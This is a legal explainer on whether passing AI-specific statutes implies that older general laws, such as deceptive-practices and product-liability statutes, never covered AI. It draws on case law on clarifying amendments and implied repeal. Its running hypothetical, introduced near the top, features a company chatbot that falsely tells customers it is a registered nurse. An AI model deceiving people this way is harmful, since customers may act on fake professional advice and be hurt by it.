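# Does enacting AI-specific rules imply that existing law never applied to AI?

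## The question and the legal terms behind it

Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have begun to pass laws that name artificial intelligence. These laws overlap with older, broader statutes on deception, defective products, discrimination and copyright, most of which were written without chatbots in mind. The overlap raises the interpretive question of whether a legislature, by writing a rule for AI, concedes that the older law never applied to AI.

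A hypothetical case shows how the question can come before a judge. A state has had a statute since 1974 that forbids "any person" to use deceptive practices in trade. In 2025, an online vitamin company's chatbot tells customers that they are talking to a registered nurse. On January 1, 2026, the state's new Chatbot Act takes effect, forbidding companies to let a chatbot pose as a human or a licensed professional. A few months later, the attorney general sues the company under the 1974 statute over the 2025 conversations. The company's lawyers reply that the 1974 statute cannot have covered chatbots, because the legislature would then have had no need for a Chatbot Act.

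The attorney general's part of this story has a real counterpart. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each in its own courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the core claim in every suit is that the company broke the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. One of Arizona's counts, which treats "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice as an unfair practice, is close to the false nurse example. In statements quoted in WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its safeguards for teenagers and called for AI policies that bind the whole industry, but did not dispute that the old statutes apply to a chatbot.

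### Three claims that people run together

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) describes a technology that "isn't squarely covered by existing law". That phrase could mean at least three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The vitamin company predicts that a judge who sees the Chatbot Act will infer that the 1974 statute did not cover chatbots. This kind of inference, that an older law did not cover something because a newer law expressly does, is called a *negative implication*. Testing the prediction requires looking at the rules judges use to read statutes, their rulings in comparable disputes, and the wording and history of the Act.

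Someone else might make a claim about how people behaved. Even if every judge in the state would apply the 1974 statute to chatbots without hesitation, companies could still have acted in 2025 as if no law bound them, officials could have waited for the Chatbot Act to give them something easier to plead, and customers could have assumed they had no complaint. Court rulings cannot settle whether any of that happened, but surveys, enforcement records and lawyers' advice can help. The law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), for instance, warned companies that attorneys general may call an undisclosed bot a deceptive practice under general consumer law, and in the same sentence referred to "the questionable merits of such claims". A company could read that and discount the old law. To show that a new AI statute *caused* the discounting, a researcher would have to compare advice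 or conduct before and after the statute.

A lack of cases does not prove that a law is inadequate. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, finds India's general Consumer Protection Act broadly adequate for AI systems that consumers deal with directly, though with some gaps. Yet no AI-related consumer cases have reached Indian courts. The paper suggests that this is because enforcers have weak technical capacity and consumers have low awareness, neither of which depends on the Act's wording.

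The third and more modest claim is that the Chatbot Act adds duties without changing what the 1974 statute covers. Testing it mostly means comparing the two texts and asking whether a company could fully obey the old one and still break the new one. California's SB 243, a statute on "companion" chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, is an easy case. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) describes the draft that the state legislature considered in July 2025, which required outside audits, yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and a reminder every three hours that the user was talking to a machine. A ban on deception contains no duty to file yearly reports, so a law that creates one implies nothing about what the ban covered. The invented Chatbot Act is harder, because a chatbot that poses as a nurse seems to break both laws, and the company's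 inference draws its force from that overlap.

### The vocabulary, applied to the example

The 1974 statute is a *generally applicable law* because it forbids conduct regardless of the technology used. The Chatbot Act is an *AI-specific rule* because its text singles out AI. A law that singled out algorithms or automated decisions would also count as AI-specific. Some laws are harder to classify. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying a musician's voice by any technological means but which the legislature clearly passed in 2024 because of AI. Bullock finds very little agreement among experts on whether such a law should be classified by its general wording or its AI-related purpose.

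Suppose the legislature had skipped the separate Act and inserted "including by means of a chatbot" into the 1974 statute. The insertion is a *clarifying amendment* if it restates what the statute already meant, and a *substantive amendment* if it changes what the law requires or permits. Courts have tests for telling the two apart. The label matters to the vitamin company because a court can treat a true clarification as a guide to what the statute meant in 2025. A legislature may try to settle the point itself with a *declaratory clause*, which states that the new law declares or clarifies existing law.

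A *savings clause*, which drafters of AI statutes often include, provides that rights and duties under other laws continue. If the Chatbot Act has one, the attorney general keeps whatever claim the 1974 statute gave her, but the clause alone doesn't settle whether that statute ever gave her a claim about chatbots. A *no-defense clause* stops the company from escaping liability by blaming the AI system, in this case by arguing that the chatbot lied and the company did not.

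The legislature could also have made the Chatbot Act a *retroactive law*, one that changes the legal consequences of acts done before its passage. American courts generally presume that a law is not retroactive unless the legislature made that intention clear. Congress could also displace the Act altogether through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law.

Suppose a customer follows the false nurse's advice and falls ill. Under *strict liability* (EU texts call it no-fault liability), she can recover for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, provided a chatbot counts as a product. Or suppose the chatbot also gives older customers fewer discounts, though nobody planned it. A claim based on that unequal effect, without proof of intent, is a *disparate impact* claim.

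### Where the answer changes the outcome

The dispute matters mainly for customers whom the chatbot deceived in 2025. Unless the Chatbot Act is retroactive, the 1974 statute is the only consumer law the state could apply to their cases. The Act plainly covers customers deceived in 2027.

The dispute also matters to people whom the new law gives no right to sue. SB 243 lets injured users sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, and Cooley called it the first AI chatbot law with such a right. New York's Senate Bill S7263 lost its private right to sue before it passed the state Senate on May 26, 2026, and that version left enforcement to the attorney general, the law firm Dechert reports. If the invented Chatbot Act followed the New York model, a customer who wanted her money back would have to rely on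 the 1974 statute, assuming it lets individuals sue. Lawyers for companies expect such attempts, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks From New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* advises companies to work out what plaintiffs could recover by "bootstrapping new laws to general consumer protection causes of action".

A new law can also leave out some harms. The July 2025 draft of SB 243 excluded bots used solely for customer service, so it might well not have covered a vitamin seller's help bot. It would be odd for a consumer protection law to leave customers of help bots with less protection than they had before, but that would happen if a court took such a statute as proof that older law never covered chatbots.

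The question also matters when a state repeals an AI law. Colorado passed SB 24-205, a broad statute on high-risk AI with duties such as bias testing. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) notes that by July 2026 the state had repealed it and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027. If passing SB 24-205 had shown that older discrimination law did not apply to AI, repealing it would have left job applicants rejected by software with the protection of neither law.

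### The argument that general law is enough

The vitamin company assumes that if the old law already covers the conduct, the new law is unnecessary. It argues that legislatures do not pass unnecessary laws, so the old law cannot have covered the conduct. Writers who distrust new AI statutes share the assumption, but they argue that old law does cover much of AI, so many of the new laws are unnecessary. Their argument therefore does not support the company's. Supporters of new statutes can reject the assumption itself, since a law may overlap with an older one and still add duties, remedies or certainty.

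Among the skeptics, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a general law, such as a ban on deception, targets the harm and the person who causes it, so it favors no technology over another and does not become outdated when the tools change. When lawyers filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had made up, judges punished them under existing professional rules. In *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be*, FIRE, a free-speech organization, objects that many AI bills would push developers to restrict what their models express, whereas courts have long experience in fitting the laws on fraud, forgery and defamation to the First Amendment. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, borrows from finance the point that a legislature that waits keeps the option of acting later, when it knows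 more about the harm.

An older reason bears most directly on the invented case. At a Washington panel in July 2023, the industry lawyer Joshua Landau warned that treating wrongs by AI and wrongs by humans differently would create loopholes and so reward unlawful behavior (Broadband Breakfast, 2023). If the vitamin company wins, a rival that paid a clerk to pose as a nurse in 2025 would be liable, but the vitamin company would not be, because it used software. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a scholarly case against technology-specific lawmaking, describes the risk more generally, saying that legislators who act on a new technology "supplant or supplement what already exists" rather than fill a void.

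Few of these writers oppose all new legislation. Rinehart would have legislatures fill any gaps in consumer protection and discrimination law. FIRE praises Utah's 2024 no-defense clause, which it says "clarifies accountability under existing statutes". But a clarification can lead readers to infer that existing law did not apply before, which the skeptics would reject. *Utah Law Makes AI Subject to Consumer Protection Laws* (Epstein, Lumm and colleagues, 2024) described Utah's act as "bringing generative AI under the scrutiny of" consumer, healthcare and financial law. A Utah company sued over a chatbot's statements in 2023 would quote that title to argue that those laws did not yet cover AI, and the state would quote FIRE in reply.

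### The reply: gaps and doubt

Supporters of new statutes have two replies, which are in slight tension. One is that general law, even where it applies, is enforced late. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) finds that existing law covers much of the AI used in housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment. But it criticizes general deception statutes as reactive because they require no audits, disclosure of training data or assessment of a system's likely effects, so enforcement may not begin until someone has been harmed. In the example, the 1974 statute lets the attorney general punish the company after customers have believed the nurse, but it never required the company to test the chatbot.

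Brennen and colleagues also found cases that existing law may not cover. Most states do not stop insurers from using data that serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and most insurance laws forbid only intentional discrimination, which is hard to attribute to a model whose workings nobody can fully trace. Price-fixing law often requires proof of an agreement, and landlords who all follow the same pricing software may never have made one. Several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, have written ordinances to address such software.

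The other reply is that general law leaves doubt, which does harm even when the old law turns out to apply. Some of the doubt comes from words like "any person". LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that existing law places duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons. This is less of an obstacle in the vitamin case, where the attorney general can plead that the company, which is a person, deceived people through its chatbot. It is a bigger obstacle where an AI agent acts in a way no human chose. In product liability, the doubt is over whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has urged a federal court to rule that ChatGPT is not one, in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A legislature could answer that question for future cases in a sentence. The model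 bill in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), drafted for three advocacy groups, says that "Chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions."

The more supporters of an AI bill stress gaps and doubts in existing law, the more they give a defendant to quote. Winters and colleagues seem aware of this. They say their bill "complements existing authorities", including deceptive-practices and product liability law, and they include a savings clause. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary was less careful with SB 243. Its analysis uses the terms "regulatory gap" and "regulatory void", though it also lists the state's ban on unfair business practices as existing law and describes the bill's duties as cumulative with those in other laws.

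American court decisions so far partly support both sides. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal opinions that involve AI, found that plaintiffs relied on pre-existing statutes rather than AI-specific ones, much as Cato would expect. It also found that several kinds of harm common in catalogs of AI incidents rarely come up in litigation, and that judges often disposed of claims on threshold questions such as standing or arbitration before considering the harm.

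Whether general law covers AI also matters in the debate over preemption. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. The idea kept returning, and that November 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Such proposals often spare "generally applicable" laws. Under one of them, the invented state could lose its Chatbot Act but keep its 1974 statute, and the outcome would then depend on whether that statute covers a chatbot. If a state tried to remove the doubt by adding chatbots to the old statute, it might turn a general law into an AI law and expose it to preemption. Cato suggests that Congress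 make clear that updating a general law to include violations by means of AI does not have that effect.

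## How courts tell a clarifying amendment from a change in the law

Adding chatbots to an old statute also raises the question of whether the new words apply to earlier conduct. Suppose the invented legislature had inserted "including by means of AI" into its 1974 ban on deceptive practices, effective January 1, 2026, instead of passing a separate Chatbot Act. If the new words only restate the ban, the attorney general can rely on them in her suit over the false nurse's conversations in 2025. If they change the ban, she has to win on the 1974 wording alone, and the company will cite the insertion as proof that the old wording didn't cover AI.

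### Rules that seem to conflict

The company's best authority is *Stone v. INS* (1995), a US Supreme Court decision on deadlines in deportation cases. The Court presumed that when Congress amends a statute, "it intends its amendment to have real and substantial effect". The company can argue that if the ban covered AI all along, the new words have no effect. The attorney general can answer that removing doubt about the law is an effect. In *O'Gilvie v. United States* (1996), taxpayers argued that because Congress had passed an amendment taxing punitive damages in cases without physical injury, it must have thought the older law left punitive damages untaxed. The Court rejected the inference, partly because Congress might simply have found the law unclear and clarified the part that concerned it.

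Another rule discourages judges from consulting the later legislature at all. In *United States v. Price* (1960), the Supreme Court warned that a later Congress's views are "a hazardous basis for inferring the intent of an earlier one", as McDonell recounts in *The Doctrine of Clarifications*. Most of the legislators who passed the 1974 ban would have left office long before 2026, and their successors' beliefs are poor evidence of what the 1974 legislators meant. The warning weakens a 2026 committee report that calls the new words a clarification, and it equally weakens the company's claim that the legislators of 2026 must have thought AI was outside the ban.

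*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) seems to support the opposite view. The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that made stations air both sides of public controversies, and gave "great weight" to a 1959 amendment in which Congress had recognized that duty as one stations already had. Much of the tension with *Price* disappears once a judge asks whether the later legislature stated its view in the amendment itself or only in a committee report. Judge Birch's opinion in *Cortes v. American Airlines, Inc* (1999), better known as *Piamba Cortes*, quotes a 1980 footnote in which the Supreme Court called a committee report's statement about what an earlier law meant "obviously less weighty" than a statement in the amendment. Legislators vote on the amendment's text and may never read the report.

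The rule that most directly answers the company comes from the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits. In *Hawkins v. United States* (1994), the Ninth Circuit observed that a legislature may amend a statute to clarify it or to correct a misreading, so an amendment "does not necessarily indicate that the unamended statute meant the opposite". The Eleventh Circuit adopted the passage in *United States v. Sepulveda* (1997). Courts can still draw that inference where something else supports it, but the amendment alone isn't enough. The presumption in *Stone* concerns how to read the new words, while *Hawkins* concerns what those words prove about the old ones, so the two cases don't really conflict.

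Legislatures do sometimes pass laws just to explain older ones. Zhang (2024), in *Legislative Statutory Interpretation*, collected 2,497 American laws, passed between 1665 and 2020, that purported to interpret earlier laws. Many had titles such as "An Act to explain an Act", and a typical preamble recited that "doubts have arisen" about the older text. Judges accepted and even encouraged the practice until the mid-nineteenth century, when growing calls for judicial independence emboldened some to resist. Zhang also found that legislatures sometimes used the form to disguise real changes, so a judge can't use the count to decide whether a particular law only explained the older one.

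### Why the label matters for past conduct

Courts have to distinguish clarifying amendments from changes in the law because of *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her employer over sexual harassment by a coworker. While her appeal was pending, Congress gave plaintiffs like her a right to damages that the federal employment discrimination statute had not provided. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new right to her case and held that judges must presume civil statutes are not retroactive.

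Under the Court's method, as McDonell describes it, a judge first looks for an express statement of the period the law covers, usually an effective date. If there is none, the judge asks whether applying the law to past events would impair rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the law applies only to the future, unless the legislature clearly stated that it wanted the law to be retroactive.

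A true clarifying amendment passes this inquiry because it attaches no new consequences. If the 1974 ban already forbade the false nurse, a 2026 sentence restating the ban adds nothing to the company's obligations in 2025. The state cannot get the same result by announcing an intention to clarify. Before *Landgraf*, a court could treat that announcement as a sign that the legislature wanted the amendment to apply retroactively. McDonell argues that after *Landgraf* an intention to clarify no longer counts as the required clear statement, so the amendment must actually restate existing law.

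Courts can still give the word "clarify" a lot of weight. In 2011 Congress amended the Clean Water Act, under a subtitle that began "to clarify", by adding two criteria for the "reasonable service charges" that federal agencies owe to city water systems. Although the act did not mention earlier years, a federal judge agreed with two cities in Washington State that the criteria applied to fees a federal agency had withheld before 2011. McDonell warns that, in extreme cases, lawmakers could use the word to get around the constitutional limits on retroactive laws.

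### What the federal appeals courts look for

Every federal appeals court in McDonell's survey except the Federal Circuit exempts clarifying amendments from the *Landgraf* presumption, but the courts disagree about how to recognize one. The main tests come from *Liquilux Gas v. Martin Gas Sales* (First Circuit, 1992), *ABKCO Music v. LaVere* (Ninth Circuit, 2000), *Piamba Cortes* (Eleventh Circuit, 1999) and *Levy v. Sterling Holding* (Third Circuit, 2008).

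| What the court considers | *Liquilux* | *ABKCO* | *Piamba Cortes* | *Levy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguity that the new words resolve | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a conflict between interpretations | Yes |
| The legislature's statement that it is clarifying | Not listed | Yes | Yes, but less if only in a committee report | Little weight |
| Fit with the old law | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with an earlier interpretation | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, the agency's |
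| Speed of the amendment | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All four courts look for ambiguity in the old wording. *Levy* concerned a US federal statute that makes corporate insiders give up profits from buying and selling their company's stock within six months. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule exempted any "grant, award or other acquisition" of stock from the company itself. "Other acquisition" could mean any acquisition, or only those that, like grants and awards, are a form of pay. In 2002 the Third Circuit leaned toward the narrower reading and let a shareholder pursue two investors over a 1999 stock conversion. In 2005 the SEC rewrote the rule to make clear that the purpose of an acquisition did not matter. In 2008 the court held that this was a clarification, so the new wording applied to the 1999 conversion and the investors won.

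When an amendment adds an example to a general phrase, as in the vitamin company's case, the central question is whether the new words fit the old text. *Liquilux* had the same pattern. A Puerto Rican gas wholesaler sued a Texas oil company under an antitrust statute that gave a local commission jurisdiction over any "gas enterprise". During the lawsuit, Puerto Rico's legislature expanded the definition of that phrase to name refineries, importers and wholesale distributors. The First Circuit held that the list clarified what the phrase had meant from the start, rather than adding businesses it had not covered before.

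In *Piamba Cortes*, Birch explicitly stated the negative implication and then rejected it. American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. One passenger's sister sued under a treaty that capped an airline's liability unless the airline was guilty of "wilful misconduct". While the case was on appeal, the United States adopted a protocol that replaced the phrase. Passengers now had to show either that the airline meant to do harm or that it was reckless and knew harm was likely. Birch called it "intuitively appealing" to conclude that the old phrase had not required such knowledge, since otherwise there would have been no need to add it. But circuit precedent barred that inference. The court examined how judges had applied the old phrase, found their explanations of "reckless disregard" unclear, and held that the protocol clarified the treaty. Rejecting the negative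 implication can hurt plaintiffs, and here it meant that the sister had to prove the pilots had actually known of the danger.

Courts disagree most about how far to trust the legislature's description of its own amendment. The Ninth Circuit's *Abkco Music, Inc. v. Stephen Lavere* (2000) concerned songs by the blues musician Robert Johnson that the Rolling Stones had recorded. The same court had held in 1995 that selling a record published the song on it, which could leave old songs without copyright. Congress responded in 1997, as Stewart and Wanat describe in *Entertainment and Copyright Law*, by providing that distributing a record before 1978 "shall not for any purpose constitute a publication of the musical work". The Ninth Circuit relied on the amendment's legislative history to accept it as a clarification, though it conceded that it was "literally true" that the amendment changed the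 law in its own circuit.

McDonell objects that such history can show what the later legislature intended but is weak evidence that the amendment restates the older law. The Third Circuit holds that the label "clarification" is not necessarily relevant. That seems the better view when a legislature has a reason to call a change a clarification, such as wanting victims of a recent scandal to be able to sue.

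An earlier court or agency interpretation that matches the new wording can help show that an amendment clarifies the law. The First Circuit counts such an interpretation in favor of clarification, and in *Levy*, the Third Circuit considered what the agency had previously said. In the Third Circuit, an amendment can count as a clarification even if it contradicts an earlier court ruling, because the ruling may have exposed the ambiguity that the legislature then resolved. The court acknowledged that the Fourth and D.C. Circuits had taken the opposite view. According to McDonell, a clarifying amendment cannot overturn an interpretation by the US Supreme Court. The *Levy* court also relied in part on *Chevron*, the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges may now give an agency's view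 less weight than the Third Circuit did.

Only the First Circuit lists speed as a factor, asking whether the amendment "follows fast upon the ambiguity's discovery". A quick amendment suggests that the legislature was correcting a misunderstanding, and it gives people less time to rely on the wrong reading.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent, customs and certain other specialized appeals, refuses to treat clarifying amendments as a separate category. In *Princess Cruises v. United States* (2005), it called the choice between change and clarification "largely unhelpful" and insisted on the ordinary *Landgraf* analysis for every amendment. It reasoned that "a precise interpretation is not the same as a range of possible interpretations". A company that relied on one reasonable reading of a vague law loses something when the legislature selects another. This approach would help the vitamin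 company only in part, because a judge who refused to apply the 2026 words to a 2025 conversation would still have to interpret the 1974 words.

### *Judd v. Weinstein*

A California harassment case shows how much can depend on reading a statute's pre-amendment wording first. The actor Ashley Judd alleged that in late 1996 or early 1997 the producer Harvey Weinstein invited her to a business breakfast at a Beverly Hills hotel, met her in his room in a bathrobe, and asked to give her a massage, which she refused. She also alleged that Weinstein later told the director Peter Jackson to avoid her, which cost her a major role in *The Lord of the Rings*. She learned of this only when Jackson described it in an interview after the accusations against Weinstein became public in late 2017, and she sued in April 2018.

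One of Judd's claims relied on section 51.9 of the California Civil Code, which forbids sexual harassment in a "business, service, or professional relationship". The section listed examples, including doctors, lawyers, landlords and teachers, and also covered any "substantially similar" relationship. It did not mention film producers. On September 19, 2018, Judge Philip Gutierrez dismissed the claim but let her add to her allegations. Eleven days later the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 224* (2018), which added "director or producer" to the list from January 1, 2019. Judd argued that the addition clarified the section and so applied to her case. She cited a bill analysis that called the mention of such relationships "almost certainly declaratory of existing law".

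In *Ashley Judd v. Harvey Weinstein, Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2019), Judge Gutierrez of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected the argument on January 9. He had already held in September 2018 that producers' working relationships differed in kind from those on the old list, and he concluded that the amendment expanded the section. He gave the bill analysis little weight because he suspected "wishful thinking". Its drafters "had every reason" to describe the old law as broad, since that would help people whom producers had harassed before 2019.

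He then drew an inference similar to the vitamin company's, but weaker. He wrote that the legislature's finding it necessary to name producers was evidence that "it may have had some doubts" about the existing law. Such doubts fall far short of proving that the existing law didn't cover producers. His ruling that the amendment was substantive also rested on his reading of the old text, which he reached without using the amendment.

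Gutierrez allowed an appeal, calling the producer question one of first impression, according to the Daily Journal's *Judd v. Weinstein* (2021). A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel revived the claim on July 29, 2020. Writing for the panel in *Ashley Judd v. Harvey Weinstein*, Judge Murguia (2020) found that the old examples all involved an imbalance of power. A teacher controls grades and a landlord controls access to the home. Similarly, a top producer can make or break an actor's career. Because Judd's claim "plainly falls" within the 1996 version of the section, the panel took "no view on whether the amendment clarified or modified existing law". It left a later factfinder to decide whether her relationship with Weinstein was really one of employment, which the section does not cover.

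Although the legislature didn't name producers until 2018, Judd's claim against Weinstein about the 1990s could proceed. The ruling has limits as a precedent for AI. The panel was predicting how California's highest court would rule, on facts that Judd had alleged but not yet proved. The statute's list was also open-ended, so a defendant couldn't treat it as complete. A ban on deceptive practices by "any person" is about as open, but a statute with a closed list of covered businesses or products would give a judge less room to include unlisted ones.

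Senate Bill 224 also made a substantive change. Plaintiffs had previously needed to prove that they could not easily end the relationship, and the California Legislature's digest describes the bill as eliminating that element of the claim. Because the same bill contained the words that Judd called a clarification, a judge has to classify each provision separately. If an AI amendment adds yearly reports and also names chatbots in an old prohibition, the new reporting requirement is no evidence that the prohibition did not already cover chatbots.

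### What a declaratory clause can do

In Judd, the only evidence of an intent to clarify was a remark in a staff analysis. A legislature can provide stronger evidence by putting a declaratory clause in the statute itself, though in California even that does not bind the courts. Gutierrez quoted *McClung v. Employment Development Department* (2004), in which the California Supreme Court called a legislature's declaration about an existing statute "but a factor for a court to consider".

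In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), a lower appeals court had ruled that lenders could not use certain letters of credit, which are bank promises to pay, after foreclosing on a property. The California legislature promptly passed an emergency statute rejecting that ruling. The state supreme court agreed that the statute confirmed what the law had been before the ruling, and applied it to the pending case.

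In *McClung*, by contrast, California's highest court held that an amendment changed the law even though the legislature had declared that it stated existing law. The court had held in 1999 that the state's employment discrimination statute did not make nonsupervisory workers personally liable for harassing a colleague. The legislature then amended the statute to impose that liability. The court refused to apply the amendment to earlier harassment because, once it had given the statute a final interpretation, a legislature that disagreed was changing the law.

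California judges would take seriously a legislative declaration that an old consumer statute had always covered chatbots, as long as the state's highest court had not already ruled otherwise. Even a nonbinding declaration would help the attorney general, because the vitamin company's inference depends on what legislators believed when they added the new words. It is hard to argue that they thought the old ban didn't cover AI when they voted for a sentence stating that it did.

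### Testing "including by means of AI"

The federal appeals courts built their tests for federal laws and rules, and a state judge would apply the state's own version to the invented statute. Under the *Levy* factors, the judge would first ask whether the 1974 ban was ambiguous. The company is a "person", and the ban has no words about the means of deception, so the attorney general would probably argue that the ban was clear and already covered the false nurse. If the judge agreed, the attorney general would win without the amendment, as Judd did. If the judge found the ban ambiguous, perhaps over whether a sentence that no employee wrote is the company's "practice", there would be an ambiguity for the amendment to clarify.

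The new words resolve that doubt. They are also consistent with the old text, because "including" normally introduces an example of what a category already contains, and nothing in the 1974 ban excluded software. The state's past conduct could favor either side. An official warning in 2024 that the ban covered chatbots would support the attorney general. If her office had told legislators in 2025 that it lacked power over chatbots and needed a new law, that testimony would be strong evidence for the company. Without such testimony, the insertion looks like a clarifying amendment under *Levy*.

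The outcome under *Liquilux* is less certain. The new words fit the old text just as well, but the First Circuit also considers how quickly the legislature acted, and ChatGPT had been publicly available since November 2022. The company could argue that the legislature waited three years while businesses settled on their own reading of the law. The attorney general would reply that the ambiguity emerged only when a defendant first raised it. The First Circuit also considers whether the amendment affirms an earlier interpretation. If no court or agency had ever applied the ban to a chatbot, the state would have no such interpretation to cite.

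Small changes in drafting could reverse the result. Suppose the legislature had added a requirement that companies tell every customer when they are talking to AI. In some settings, a company can stay silent about this without deceiving anyone, so the requirement would create a duty that the ban did not contain. Under *Landgraf*, it would presumably apply only to conversations from 2026 onward. The attorney general could still sue over the false nurse under the 1974 wording.

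### When the AI law is a separate act

In the original hypothetical, the legislature left the 1974 statute alone and passed a separate Chatbot Act. The clarification tests fit this case badly because they compare two versions of the same text, so the company needs a different argument. It can argue that the Act shows what the older statute meant, but *Price* is an obstacle to that argument. Or it can argue that the Act took chatbots out of the older statute. Lawyers call this an *implied repeal*, in which a later law cancels all or part of an earlier one without saying so.

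American courts presume that a new law doesn't implicitly repeal an older one. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that if two statutes can coexist, judges must treat each as effective unless Congress clearly expressed a different intention. Courts recognize exceptions, going back at least to *Posadas v. National City Bank* (1936), when the two laws conflict irreconcilably or when the later law covers the whole subject of the earlier one and is clearly meant to replace it. A company can obey both a ban on deceptive practices and a ban on chatbots that pose as nurses, so the overlap between those laws isn't a conflict.

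The Chatbot Act and the 1974 statute could conflict if the Act expressly allowed a bot to use a human name as long as the website's terms mentioned AI, but the attorney general called the name deceptive under the older statute. A judge might then follow the Act's permission because it is more specific, and leave the older ban in force for everything else.

Implied repeal also contradicts the vitamin company's main argument, because the Chatbot Act could remove chatbots from the 1974 statute only if that statute had covered them. And a repeal on January 1, 2026, would not necessarily excuse conduct in 2025. Under a general federal statute, repealing a federal law does not release anyone from a penalty already incurred unless the repealing act expressly provides for it, and many states have a similar rule.

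The remaining argument is that a series of later, specific statutes can show how judges should read an older general one. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument for tobacco in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), but the Third Circuit rejected one for data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The related assumption that legislators avoid overlapping laws is partly a factual claim, which researchers can test by surveying legislative drafters.

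### A statutory answer from Canada

Canada's Parliament has dealt with the negative implication by statute. Under section 45 of the federal Interpretation Act, an amendment does not count as a declaration that the earlier law was different or that Parliament thought it was, and neither a repeal nor an amendment involves "any declaration as to the previous state of the law". If a Canadian statute on deceptive marketing gained the words "including by means of AI", a defendant could not treat the addition as Parliament's admission that the statute had not already covered AI. The section would also weaken the kind of inference from repeal that someone might draw from Colorado's withdrawal of SB 24-205.

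Under section 45, a judge cannot treat the mere fact of an amendment as a declaration about the earlier law, but can still conclude from the words and their context that the law changed. The section's text concerns amendments and repeals, so a defendant could argue that it does not strictly apply to a separate AI act that leaves the older law untouched, although its reasoning extends to such an act easily enough.

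American codes more often preserve the legal effect of words that a legislature keeps. Section 5 of California's Civil Code requires judges to treat provisions that are substantially the same as earlier law as continuations of it, not new enactments. Under section 9605 of the state's Government Code, unaltered parts of an amended statute count as law from their original date, while new provisions count as enacted when the amendment passed. That supports the attorney general's argument that "any person" has had the same force since 1974. The company would cite the rule on new provisions, and the judge would still have to decide whether "including by means of AI" added anything. US tax legislation sometimes comes closer to the Canadian approach by including a "no inference" sentence, which forbids readers to use an amendment to draw conclusions about the earlier law. An AI statute could include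 the same sentence.

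## Court rulings after other fields received their own statutes

A seed dealer, a hotel chain and the federal government have all argued, about other technologies, that a new, narrow statute would be pointless if an old, broad one already applied. The vitamin company's lawyers would be making the same argument about AI. Seven rulings, six from the US Supreme Court and one from a federal appeals court, come closest to the AI dispute. Four rejected the argument and three accepted some version of it. Because these are selected cases rather than a representative sample, the ratio can't be used to estimate how often American courts accept the argument.

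### Living things and the plant statutes

In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. Federal patent law covers "any" new and useful "manufacture, or composition of matter", wording almost unchanged since 1793. An examiner allowed the claims on Chakrabarty's method of making the bacterium but rejected those on the bacterium itself, partly because it was alive. The government defended the rejection before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) by pointing to two later statutes. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 offered patents on new plants that breeders reproduce asexually, for example by grafting. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 offered similar protection for plants grown from seed and expressly excluded bacteria. The government argued that Congress would have needed neither act if the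 general law already covered living things.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, rejected the argument after looking at the problems Congress was trying to solve. Patent officials had treated plants as products of nature since 1889, when they refused a patent on a fiber found in pine needles. Breeders also had trouble describing their inventions in writing, as patent law requires, because a new plant might differ from an old one only in color or perfume. The 1930 act addressed both problems. The 1970 act came after breeders had learned to grow new varieties reliably from seed. Burger found nothing in the record to explain why bacteria were excluded, but he noted that the Patent Office had already granted patents on bacteria under the general law, so Congress might have seen no need to include them.

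One document did support the government, a 1930 letter in which the Secretary of Agriculture told Congress that people understood the patent laws to cover only "the field of inanimate nature". Burger gave the letter little weight because the scope of patent law was "beyond [the Secretary's] competence".

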